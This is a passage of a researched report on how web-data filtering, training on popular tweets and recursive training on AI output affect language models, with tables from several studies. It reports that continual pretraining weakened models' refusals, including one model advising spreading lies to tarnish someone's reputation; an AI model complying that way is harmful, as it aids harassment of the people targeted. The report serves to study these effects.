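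Beam's pipeline is also selective. Of 101 trillion tokens of general English web text, 47 trillion remained after deduplication, 15 trillion after rule-based filters and 6.7 trillion after the classifier. The classifier therefore processes less than a sixth of the original text, but it removes over half of what it processes.

Developers increasingly use scores to decide how often to repeat a page in training, as well as whether to include it. For educational text from the web, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives high-scoring pages a weight of 4, medium ones 1 and low ones 0. Olmo 3 sorts pages into 24 topics, ranks them by quality within each topic and can repeat the best ones up to seven times. Reflection keeps the top 45 percent of its English web text and repeats the best of it about twice.

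Repeating high-scoring pages magnifies a filter's mistakes. Suppose 6 hook-driven pages and 96 others pass the filter in the earlier example. If those 6 score highly enough to appear seven times each, while the others appear once, hook-driven pages rise from about 6 to about 30 percent of the corpus.

Topic weights also affect what ends up in the training data. The Olmo 3 developers substantially increased the share of science and software pages based on results from their test tasks. In a shorter, later stage of training, they also used posts from academically relevant Reddit forums, but first had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 percent of that stage. This kind of rewriting can keep the information in a post while removing its hook.

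The new classifiers may favor AI-written pages. The filters for DCLM and Olmo 3 learned partly from chatbot answers as examples of good text, so they could be more likely to keep pages that sound like a chatbot. AI-written pages would then make up a larger share of the corpus than of the web. Running such a filter on pages of known origin would show whether this happens.

### Whose writing the filters remove

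A filter that learns from one group's preferred texts can mistake that group's style for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) applied a recreation of GPT-3's filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary awards.

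*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose websites filters remove. The study collected 10.3 million descriptions that people had written of themselves on their websites, identified the writers' interests, occupations and locations, and applied ten filters. Some quality filters acted more like topic filters. Filters meant to keep only English text also removed some English pages from certain parts of the world.

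*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs meant to remove toxic text often show racial and linguistic bias. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while an Nvidia classifier scored English sites higher. Developers usually apply DCLM's filter only to English text, so this may do little harm, but it shows that the score doesn't measure quality in general.

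Classifiers also make errors that have little to do with who wrote a page. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built like DCLM's and found informative, well-written pages that scored 0 percent and nonsense that scored 100 percent. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found a classifier that favored short texts because its examples of good text were short. According to the study, such filters help mainly by removing the worst pages, even when the pages they keep don't resemble the examples. This would explain how a filter can improve a model's test scores while ranking the remaining pages poorly.

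### What leading developers do not disclose

OpenAI described GPT-3's training mix and filter in 2020, but it has published nothing comparable for its current models. Anthropic and Google haven't published their full filtering recipes either. Outsiders don't know which examples of good text these companies use, how many pages they discard or how often they repeat the rest.

Even fairly detailed reports leave gaps. Reflection gives token counts for each stage of Beam's web pipeline, but it doesn't name the companies that supplied some of the crawled pages, and the pipeline's extraction program is proprietary.

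Developers could disclose their filters' effect on hook-driven text without releasing a corpus. They could run the filters on a few thousand pages labeled as hook-driven or not, and publish the share of each kind that passes, along with how often they repeat each kind in training.

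## What training on popular posts does to a model

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared chat models they had trained on tweets with hundreds of reactions to models trained on tweets with none. "Brain rot" is slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. The researchers revised the paper in October 2026, and Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) reports that the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted it.

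### Popular tweets and ignored tweets

Xing and colleagues started with four small models that already worked as chatbots: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

Researchers built two sets of about 1.22 million tokens each from a collection of public tweets. The popular set contains tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contains tweets with more than 100 tokens and no reactions. They used length as well as popularity because an author's fame can make a poor post popular, and because short posts tend to have less substance.

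They also sorted tweets by style, without looking at reactions. GPT-4o-mini labeled tweets as junk if they contained, for example, clickbait wording, exaggerated claims, conspiracy theories or boasts about a perfect life. It labeled tweets as high quality if they were accurate, well sourced or carefully reasoned. These labels matched human judgments 76 percent of the time.

The researchers continued pretraining each model with three passes over a mix of junk and control tweets. They then instruction-tuned it, the part of post-training that uses example answers, on 5,000 examples from a public collection called Alpaca. Without this step, the models followed instructions so poorly that many tests would have measured little else. The baseline model received the same instruction tuning but no tweets.

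### What happened to Llama 3 8B

The researchers tested four things:

- **Reasoning:** ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from grade school, which the models answered with and without writing out their reasoning.
- **Long texts:** RULER, 13 tasks that involve finding or combining information in about 4,000 tokens of text.
- **Safety:** AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how far each response complied, so a higher score means more risk.
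- **Personality:** TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire about what the model would do in various situations.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as the share of popular tweets in its training text rises. All scores are out of 100.

| Measure | No tweets | 0% popular | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
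| Science questions, without reasoning | 47.5 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| Long texts, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Long texts, extracting common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
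| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

Training only on popular tweets did much more damage than training only on control tweets. But with 20 percent popular tweets, no score in the table differs from the control by more than a point. This matters because popular tweets would make up a small part of almost any real corpus. Even in the researchers' own collection, fewer than 3 percent of tweets had more than 500 reactions.

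Texas A&M Stories gives an example of the change in safety. Before the training, one of the models refused when asked for the best way to tarnish somebody's reputation. After training only on junk, it recommended spreading "lies, gossip, or bad news about them."

The personality scores are harder to interpret. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control tweets alone, and it was lower with half popular tweets than with none. Its narcissism score fell below the baseline and then rose above it. The other models had no comparable jump in psychopathy. After training only on popular tweets, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1, Qwen3 4B scored 2.1 and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 12.2. These results do not establish that popular posts generally raise psychopathy scores.

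Some published figures for this experiment differ because the researchers changed the control group. In the earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, control tweets could have up to 500 reactions, and Texas A&M Stories still describes that group. The revised paper's main table still contains some older scores, including a control risk score of 77.6, which is 68.0 in the appendix. So changing the control tweets, or perhaps repeating the training, can move this score by almost 10 points. The tables list one score per condition, with no range across repeated runs.

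### Larger and smaller effects in other models

All four models did worse after training on popular tweets than after training on control tweets, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Science questions with reasoning: no tweets | Control | Popular | Long texts: no tweets | Control | Popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
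| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |

On the science questions, the average gap between training on popular tweets and training on control tweets is 7.5 points. Llama, the most sensitive of the four models, accounts for half of that gap and is the subject of most of the paper's detailed analysis. Qwen3 4B, the newest model, changed least. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's original pretraining affects how vulnerable it is.

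Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Llama 3 70B, almost nine times as large as the 8B model, fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on science questions without written reasoning, close to the smaller model's drop. But the researchers report no control run for the larger model, so retraining itself may have caused some of the decline.

### How much damage ordinary text does

Control tweets also harmed Llama, whose score on the science questions with reasoning fell from 77.2 to 72.1. To find out how much damage comes from continual pretraining in general, Xing and colleagues repeated the training with two other kinds of text: C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, and a random sample of tweets.

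| Training text | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Llama's score on the science questions fell 20 points after training on popular tweets and 10.6 points after training on ordinary web pages. More than half of the decline could therefore come from retraining a finished model on almost any new text. Random tweets lowered the score no more than web pages did.

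Long-text scores, by contrast, fell by 17.5 points after training on random tweets and 22.9 after training on popular ones, while web pages did little harm. Something common to tweets, probably their short length, seems to matter more here than their popularity.

Xing and colleagues point out that the damage isn't limited to an extreme selection, because random tweets, which resemble what a crawler might collect, also cause it. Much of the damage is therefore not specific to popular posts, and the gap between training on random tweets and training on short, popular ones is a better estimate of what selection adds. That gap is 9.6 points on the science questions, 5.4 on long texts and 5.7 on risk.

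The risk score rose with every kind of text, including web pages. Earlier research had found that harmless training data can weaken a chatbot's refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same problem with 10,000 reasoning examples that contain no harmful content. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in a scientific context.

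The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, also made a large difference. At ten times the usual rate, Llama scored 40.3 on long texts after training on control tweets and 11.6 after training on popular ones. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6. Popular tweets lowered the score more than control tweets at every rate, but control tweets at the highest rate lowered it more than popular tweets at the usual rate.

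After a single pass through the training data, the model trained on popular tweets scored 72.3 on long texts, compared with 91.7 for the control, so the lower score did not require repeated exposure.

### Separating popularity from length

Because popular tweets in the experiment were also short, Xing and colleagues tested popularity and length separately. They compared tweets with more than 500 reactions to tweets with none, regardless of length, and tweets under 30 tokens to tweets over 100, regardless of popularity. The table shows how much Llama's scores changed in each comparison.

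| Measure | Popular compared with ignored | Short compared with long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, with reasoning | −16.6 | −10.0 |
| Long texts | −13.7 | −16.9 |
| Risk on harmful requests | +6.4 | +28.6 |

Popularity made more difference than length on the science questions, but length made somewhat more difference on long texts and much more on safety. The claim in the paper's abstract that popularity is a better indicator of the damage than length is therefore too broad.

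The researchers offer a plausible reason for the effect on long texts. A model that trains on stretches of fewer than 30 tokens gets no practice at using information from far back in a text. A corpus of short encyclopedia entries might have a similar effect.

### What popularity might stand for

The effect of popularity is harder to explain, because the models were trained on the text of the tweets and not on their like counts. Popularity can affect a model only if popular tweets differ in content from ignored ones. Xing and colleagues checked several possible differences.

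Repetition doesn't explain the result. About 5 percent of the popular tweets were exact copies of others, compared with 14 percent of the control tweets. The two sets also had nearly the same variety of words.

Popular tweets were more negative than control tweets, with negative sentiment averaging 0.175 compared with 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also angrier and more toxic, and contained "I" and similar words more often. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts. Xing and colleagues describe these features as possible links between popularity and the damage, not as proven causes.

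The tweets sorted by style provide some evidence against toxicity as the explanation. Compared with high-quality tweets, those labeled as junk were more toxic by 0.036, a larger difference than the 0.021 between popular and control tweets. Yet they did less damage:

| Share of tweets labeled as junk | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
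| 0% | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 77.6 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 77.3 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| 80% | 77.6 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

Llama matched the baseline on the science questions once a fifth of the tweets were high-quality. The risk score was high in every condition and almost the same at the highest and lowest shares of junk, so it didn't depend on that share in any simple way.

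These results are especially relevant to hooks because GPT-4o-mini labeled tweets as junk based on features such as clickbait wording, whereas a short, popular tweet may contain no hook. In this experiment, text full of hook-like features did little lasting harm to reasoning unless the model was trained on almost nothing else. The labels are imperfect, and GPT-4o-mini also labeled very short tweets without context as junk, so length may explain part of the remaining damage.

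Popularity could still be a proxy for something nobody measured. A famous singer's "Thank you, London!" can get thousands of likes from people who were at the concert, but it contains almost no context for predicting the next word. Popular tweets may depend more than ignored ones on photos, news or what fans already know. They may also come from different kinds of accounts or cover different subjects.

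Xing and colleagues acknowledge that popularity partly reflects an author's influence and that their engagement measure isn't independent of meaning. They also say their data can't isolate the effect of particular content, such as misinformation. Comparing popular and ignored tweets by the same authors, on the same subjects and of the same length and tone, would show whether any effect remains.

### Answers without reasoning

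The science questions came with a prompt to think step by step, but models trained on popular tweets often answered straight away. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers by type. They counted three types as "thought-skipping": giving no reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and leaving out steps of a plan.

After training on short, popular tweets, Llama got 501 of the 1,172 questions wrong, and it had written no reasoning for about 375 of those (75 percent). After training on short tweets chosen without regard to popularity, it got 402 wrong and had written no reasoning for about 120 of them (30 percent). Both sets of tweets were short, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

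The model may have lost the habit of writing out its reasoning, or it may have become worse at reasoning. The scores suggest some of both. Llama trained on popular tweets scored 14.9 points below the control when it was supposed to reason in writing, but it still scored 4.6 points below without written reasoning.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave the damaged model a critique of its answer and told it to try again. When the model wrote its own critiques, it skipped less reasoning but made even more errors overall. After six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as often as the baseline and gave many more correct answers.

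Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage affects more than format, because the model couldn't find its own mistakes. But even undamaged small models may be poor at finding their own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so its knowledge, rather than Llama's recovered ability, may explain some of the improvement.

### How far later training repairs the damage

The researchers then tried to undo the damage by training the model further. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to the full Alpaca collection of about 50,000, which contains 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular tweets. Separately, they trained the damaged model on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets.

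Instruction tuning worked better, but the best repaired models remained well behind the baseline:

| Measure | Gap to the baseline before repair | Gap after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, with reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Long-text performance recovered by more than half, but reasoning hardly improved. The researchers had seen a similar pattern with the first 5,000 examples. These raised the long-text score of the model trained on popular tweets from about 30 to 72, but did not narrow its gap with the control on science questions answered without written reasoning.

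This is good evidence that a small amount of general instruction tuning doesn't repair the damage. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the change is persistent, because both remedies were mild. Control tweets lower a healthy model's scores, so they are an odd choice for restoring a damaged one. Alpaca consists of general requests with mostly short answers and gives a model little practice working through a problem. Commercial developers use far more post-training, often including tasks that reward a model for reaching the correct answer. The researchers did not test whether that would restore the model's reasoning.

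### From 1.2 million tokens to trillions

Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, almost 5 million times as many as the popular set. In such a mix, popular tweets would be scattered among science papers, code and ordinary web pages. The experiment changed an already finished chatbot through continual pretraining on tweets alone.

Xing and colleagues reply that they are concerned with continual pretraining and never meant to simulate pretraining from scratch. Other text may dilute such posts much less in continual pretraining. They also calculate that social and user-generated material makes up about 17 percent of The Pile. That figure is weak evidence about short viral posts, since none of The Pile's 22 parts is a collection of tweets.

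The experiment is most relevant to a developer who regularly updates a model on social media posts. Even then, the results suggest that mixing in other text would prevent much of the harm. Llama did about as well with 20 percent popular tweets as with none, although the remaining 80 percent were also tweets.

The researchers also warn against applying their results to all social media. They chose Twitter because its posts are short and come with counts of likes, reposts and replies, while Reddit threads often contain longer arguments and explanations. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, on Twitter or elsewhere, or to have tested the effect of popular posts on a model pretrained from scratch.

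### Whether models inherit the style of their training text

Xing and colleagues measured their models' capabilities, safety and answers to a personality questionnaire, but not whether the models began to write like viral tweets. A model that predicts text should pick up the style of its corpus, but there is little direct evidence on clickbait or outrage. The best evidence concerns toxic language.

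*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports on a series of models trained with increasing amounts of toxic text. Before post-training, the models trained with more of it wrote more toxic text. They were also better at recognizing toxicity, and their internal representation of it was easier to separate from other features, which made the toxicity easier to reduce afterward. The researchers warn that too much toxic data can reverse this advantage, and they did not determine the best amount.

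If the same holds for hooks, a model that has seen some clickbait could be easier to steer away from it than one that has seen none. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), citing earlier research, similarly notes that a model may not be able to handle unsafe requests if its developers filter out all unsafe text. But hooks may not behave like toxicity. Insults are fairly easy to recognize, while a hook can be a polite sentence that withholds the important part.

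*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes human-like biases in models, such as favoring information that fits earlier assumptions. It attributes these biases to training data and model design, but does not trace them to popular text in particular.

Exaggeration in headlines resembles clickbait. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) tested chat models that wrote headlines for scientific abstracts. The models exaggerated in 17.5 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent in an earlier study of press releases written by people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 12.9 percent. The chatbots did not exaggerate more than the human writers whose habits they might have inherited, though these models are now old and the two percentages come from separate studies.

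This fits the positive tone that Dolezal and colleagues found on AI-written web pages and the tidy, heavily argued text that Zhang and colleagues got when they asked models for popular answers. Much of this default style probably comes from post-training, which rewards helpful and polite responses.

A model may keep its earlier habits even after its default style changes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that models trained further on cleaner text produced less toxic language when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts could still draw it out. The researchers questioned whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text this way. Post-training has improved a great deal since 2020, but Xing and colleagues' results suggest that the behavior it teaches can be fragile, since training on even ordinary web pages made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests.

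Post-training therefore seems to suppress inherited styles more than it removes them. That may be enough for most users, because a chatbot that can write clickbait but rarely does is not a problem in ordinary use. The suppressed styles matter more when someone asks for a post that will go viral, or when a developer retrains the model on new text and weakens the suppression.

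## Model collapse from repeated training on AI output

Xing and colleagues trained models on tweets and tested them, but did not train further models on the output. When developers train new models on text from older ones, errors and omissions can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early model collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late model collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

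### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The basic mechanism doesn't require a language model. Suppose the weights of a bakery's loaves follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A program does the following:

1. It weighs n loaves and calculates their mean and variance.
2. It draws n imaginary loaves from a bell curve with that mean and variance.
3. It calculates the mean and variance of the imaginary loaves, and repeats from step 2.

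The program uses maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the sample most probable. For the variance, this is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. After t rounds, the expected variance is

E[σₜ²] = σ₀² · ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ

With 100 loaves, each round keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, so an average of about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds. Most runs end with less, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average. Half of all runs end with less than about 13 percent.

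Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the starting value. With 100 loaves, half of all runs have less than about 36 percent of the original variance left after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a random error that later rounds don't correct.

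Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 loaves, the biased estimate still keeps 99 percent of the variance on average after 100 rounds. A training corpus contains far more than 10,000 texts, but perhaps only a few about any rare subject.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one in 1,000 posts about bread describes salt-rising bread, which rises without yeast. A model learns this frequency exactly, then writes 1,000 new posts about bread, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions salt-rising bread is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, the next model can't learn about it, and neither can any later model trained the same way. After ten rounds, the chance that the subject has disappeared is about 84 percent.

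Without outside text, this process ends with a single kind of post. Each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so salt-rising bread has a 99.9 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

Real models add further errors. A model may be unable to represent some patterns however much data it gets, and training may not find the best version of the model.

### Nine rounds of training on generated text

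Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it write the next 64 tokens after every 64-token passage in those articles, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this text and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

The researchers used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations, which were trained only on generated text. It rose only slightly when the researchers included a random 10 percent of the original articles in each generation's training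 data.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a passage about Revival architecture, and the ninth-generation model with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Overall, later models lost variety, writing more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also accumulated errors, writing some passages that the first model would almost never have produced.

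The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations at each step. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI* that such methods overrepresent common text even if the model is perfect. Chatbots usually pick tokens with more randomness. The experiment also used a very small model and, in its harsher version, threw away all the human text after the first round.

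### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if developers keep the old data. They pretrained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new stories, and each generation predicted the original stories less well. In the other, the next model trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, and later models did as well as the first or better.

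Keeping more data does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger and larger set of new ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model shows why. Each round fits a line, or its equivalent in d dimensions, to T data points per round with noise of variance σ². The fitted line then generates the data for the next round. After n rounds, the expected error is:

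- Replacing the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- Adding to the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

When new data replace the old, every round adds its full error to the errors of earlier rounds. If the new data are instead added to the old, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise moves the line 1/i as much. Because the error is squared, round i adds only 1/i² of the full error. Over all rounds, these fractions sum to no more than π²/6, about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the error of a model trained only on real data.

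| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing with a growing set | Adding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Models can lose variety even when their error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When they added the generated faces to the originals, the error still rose slowly. The models kept producing faces of different genders but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

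### Whether small amounts of AI text do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their linear model, as little as 1 percent synthetic data can keep a larger training set from improving performance. When there are many training examples for each feature of the data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise, d is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data reduces the first term but not the second. The table shows the error for σ² = 1 and c² = 1. Dohmatob and colleagues label synthetic data with c² = 1 very low quality.

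| Examples per feature | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 25% synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0725 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0626 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |

So 1 percent synthetic data does set a limit, but the limit is so low that it becomes noticeable only with thousands of examples per feature. Later work often omits this detail. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), for example, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

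This harm can occur without repeated training or AI-written text. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that differ systematically from the data they test the model on. By that definition, hook-heavy pages written by people could also limit how well a model learns to write plain explanations.

The two linear models give different results mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the generated data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, more real data makes the first generator more accurate, which improves its output. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch c² fixed regardless of the amount of data. Which assumption fits better depends on whether better language models write text closer to human writing in both variety and accuracy.

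Neither team's language experiments settle this. Dohmatob and colleagues found that mixing generated stories into the training data slowed the improvement of a small GPT-2 model, and they expect the improvement to level off eventually. But the "real" stories in both teams' experiments came from language models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one, Mixtral in the other), so they couldn't measure how much of the variety in human writing gets lost.

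### Different definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions, some of which conflict. If collapse means that error grows without limit, adding new data to old prevents it in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model. If it means that more data stops helping, 1 percent synthetic data can cause it. If it means that rare cases disappear, it can happen while the average error barely changes.

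Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that researchers too often ignore how long collapse takes. If a corpus has D texts of N equally common kinds, and each round replaces every text, only one kind is left after around D × log N rounds. With a million texts of 1,000 kinds, that is about 7 million rounds. Total collapse is therefore not a present threat, but individual rare kinds can disappear within a few rounds.

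### Which assumptions fit the web

Complete replacement is unrealistic for a general web corpus. Developers can still use Common Crawl's older archives, as Olmo 3's developers did. People also keep writing, so each new crawl adds new human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments did not include new human text, which makes them pessimistic in that respect.

A falling share of human text is more realistic, because AI systems write or edit perhaps a third to a half of new pages. Old human pages remain in the archives, but developers train on a selection of the available text, and one who wants recent material may use few of them. Continual pretraining on last month's posts comes closest to replacement, but even then the model starts with what it learned from older text.

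The web also contains the output of many different models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models training on one another's text. One model's text could supply what another has lost, but only if they have lost different things. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give the same answers, which suggests that they have similar gaps.

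### Repeated training on platform text

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) combine several of these conditions in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. In each of 20 generations, they took a fresh copy of one of four models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters and trained it on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool. They then added the model's new texts and new human texts to the pool in a fixed proportion. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate the quality of the output, and embedding distances to measure its variety in meaning.

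For tweets, quality and variety hardly changed over the 20 generations when AI wrote one-sixteenth of the new text. They declined when the share was one-eighth and declined more at one-quarter, but the damage didn't increase much beyond one-half. Keeping old data and adding new human text therefore did not fully protect these models.

The results also varied by type of text. One of the two Reddit collections lost both quality and variety, while the other lost little of either. Wikipedia text declined most when the share of AI text was intermediate. The researchers suspect this happened because the models' biases interacted with the human text.

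To find out which properties of the human text matter, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters. For each cluster, they ran one chain of 20 generations with an AI share of one-eighth and another with a share of one-quarter, making 1,600 chains in all. The table shows the statistically significant associations across all the chains.

| Property of the human text | Loss of variety in meaning | Loss of quality |
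| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More variety in meaning | No clear link | Smaller |
| More positive tone | No clear link | Smaller |
| Longer texts | No clear link | Larger |
| More variety in wording | Larger | Larger |

The last row is surprising and may have the wrong sign. The researchers measured variety in wording with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts are less varied, and they don't mention reversing the score in their description of the method. If they didn't reverse it, the result means that repetitive wording makes the decline worse. Whatever its sign, the association was the most consistent in the study, appearing in 11 of the 18 analyses.

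In another experiment, the researchers trained models on all three platforms' text together and asked for tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs separately. They tested whether the properties of each platform's human text predicted the decline in each kind of output. Only 3 of the 21 significant associations linked one platform's human text to another platform's output. The researchers ran 72 of these cross-platform tests, so chance alone would produce about 3 or 4 significant results.

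This suggests that a decline in the variety of tweets need not spread to encyclopedia articles written by the same model. The experiment could have missed small effects because it used only 200 chains. It also measured only quality and variety, but Xing and colleagues found that training on tweets can lower a model's scores on science questions.

Political opinions also shifted when the human text was tweets by US senators. Strongly left-wing or right-wing collections led to more moderate output over the generations, as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Moderately left-wing collections led to output further to the left, and moderately right-wing ones to output that leaned left, so a tendency toward the middle doesn't explain all three patterns.

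Kovač and colleagues tested only small models and English text, and no person decided which outputs to keep.

### One outside example per round

Caswell reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* (June 2026) that tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. The French report *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (June 2026) names a paper in *Physical Review Letters* as its source. The finding matches that of *Lost in Retraining*, a preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) that is probably an earlier version of that paper.

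Jangjoo and colleagues studied simple statistical models that learn repeatedly from their own output. They found that including a single example from a fixed outside source in every round can prevent collapse, no matter how many examples the model generates. Generating more examples dilutes the outside one but also reduces the random error in each round, and the two effects balance.

Even when human posts prevent total collapse, a model's output can still differ widely from them. Suppose half of all human posts recommend letting dough rise overnight, and each training round includes one randomly chosen human post. According to Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the share of generated posts that recommend it is equally likely, in the long run, to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. With 50 human posts per round, the share typically stays within about 5 percentage points of 50 percent.

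Preserving rare views takes more human posts. If 1 percent of people hold a view and each training round includes one human post, the view's share is below 0.1 percent about 90 percent of the time. Keeping the share within about half a percentage point of its true value takes around 200 human posts per round. These are long-run figures, which take many rounds to apply if the model generates a lot of text. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions.

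### Ignoring the easiest tokens

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a way to contain collapse, citing a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues proposed the method, truncated cross-entropy, in *ForTIFAI*. They noticed that a model tends to assign higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in text it hasn't seen. Their training program therefore sets the penalty to zero whenever the model already gives the correct token a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. The model then learns only from the tokens it gives lower probabilities.

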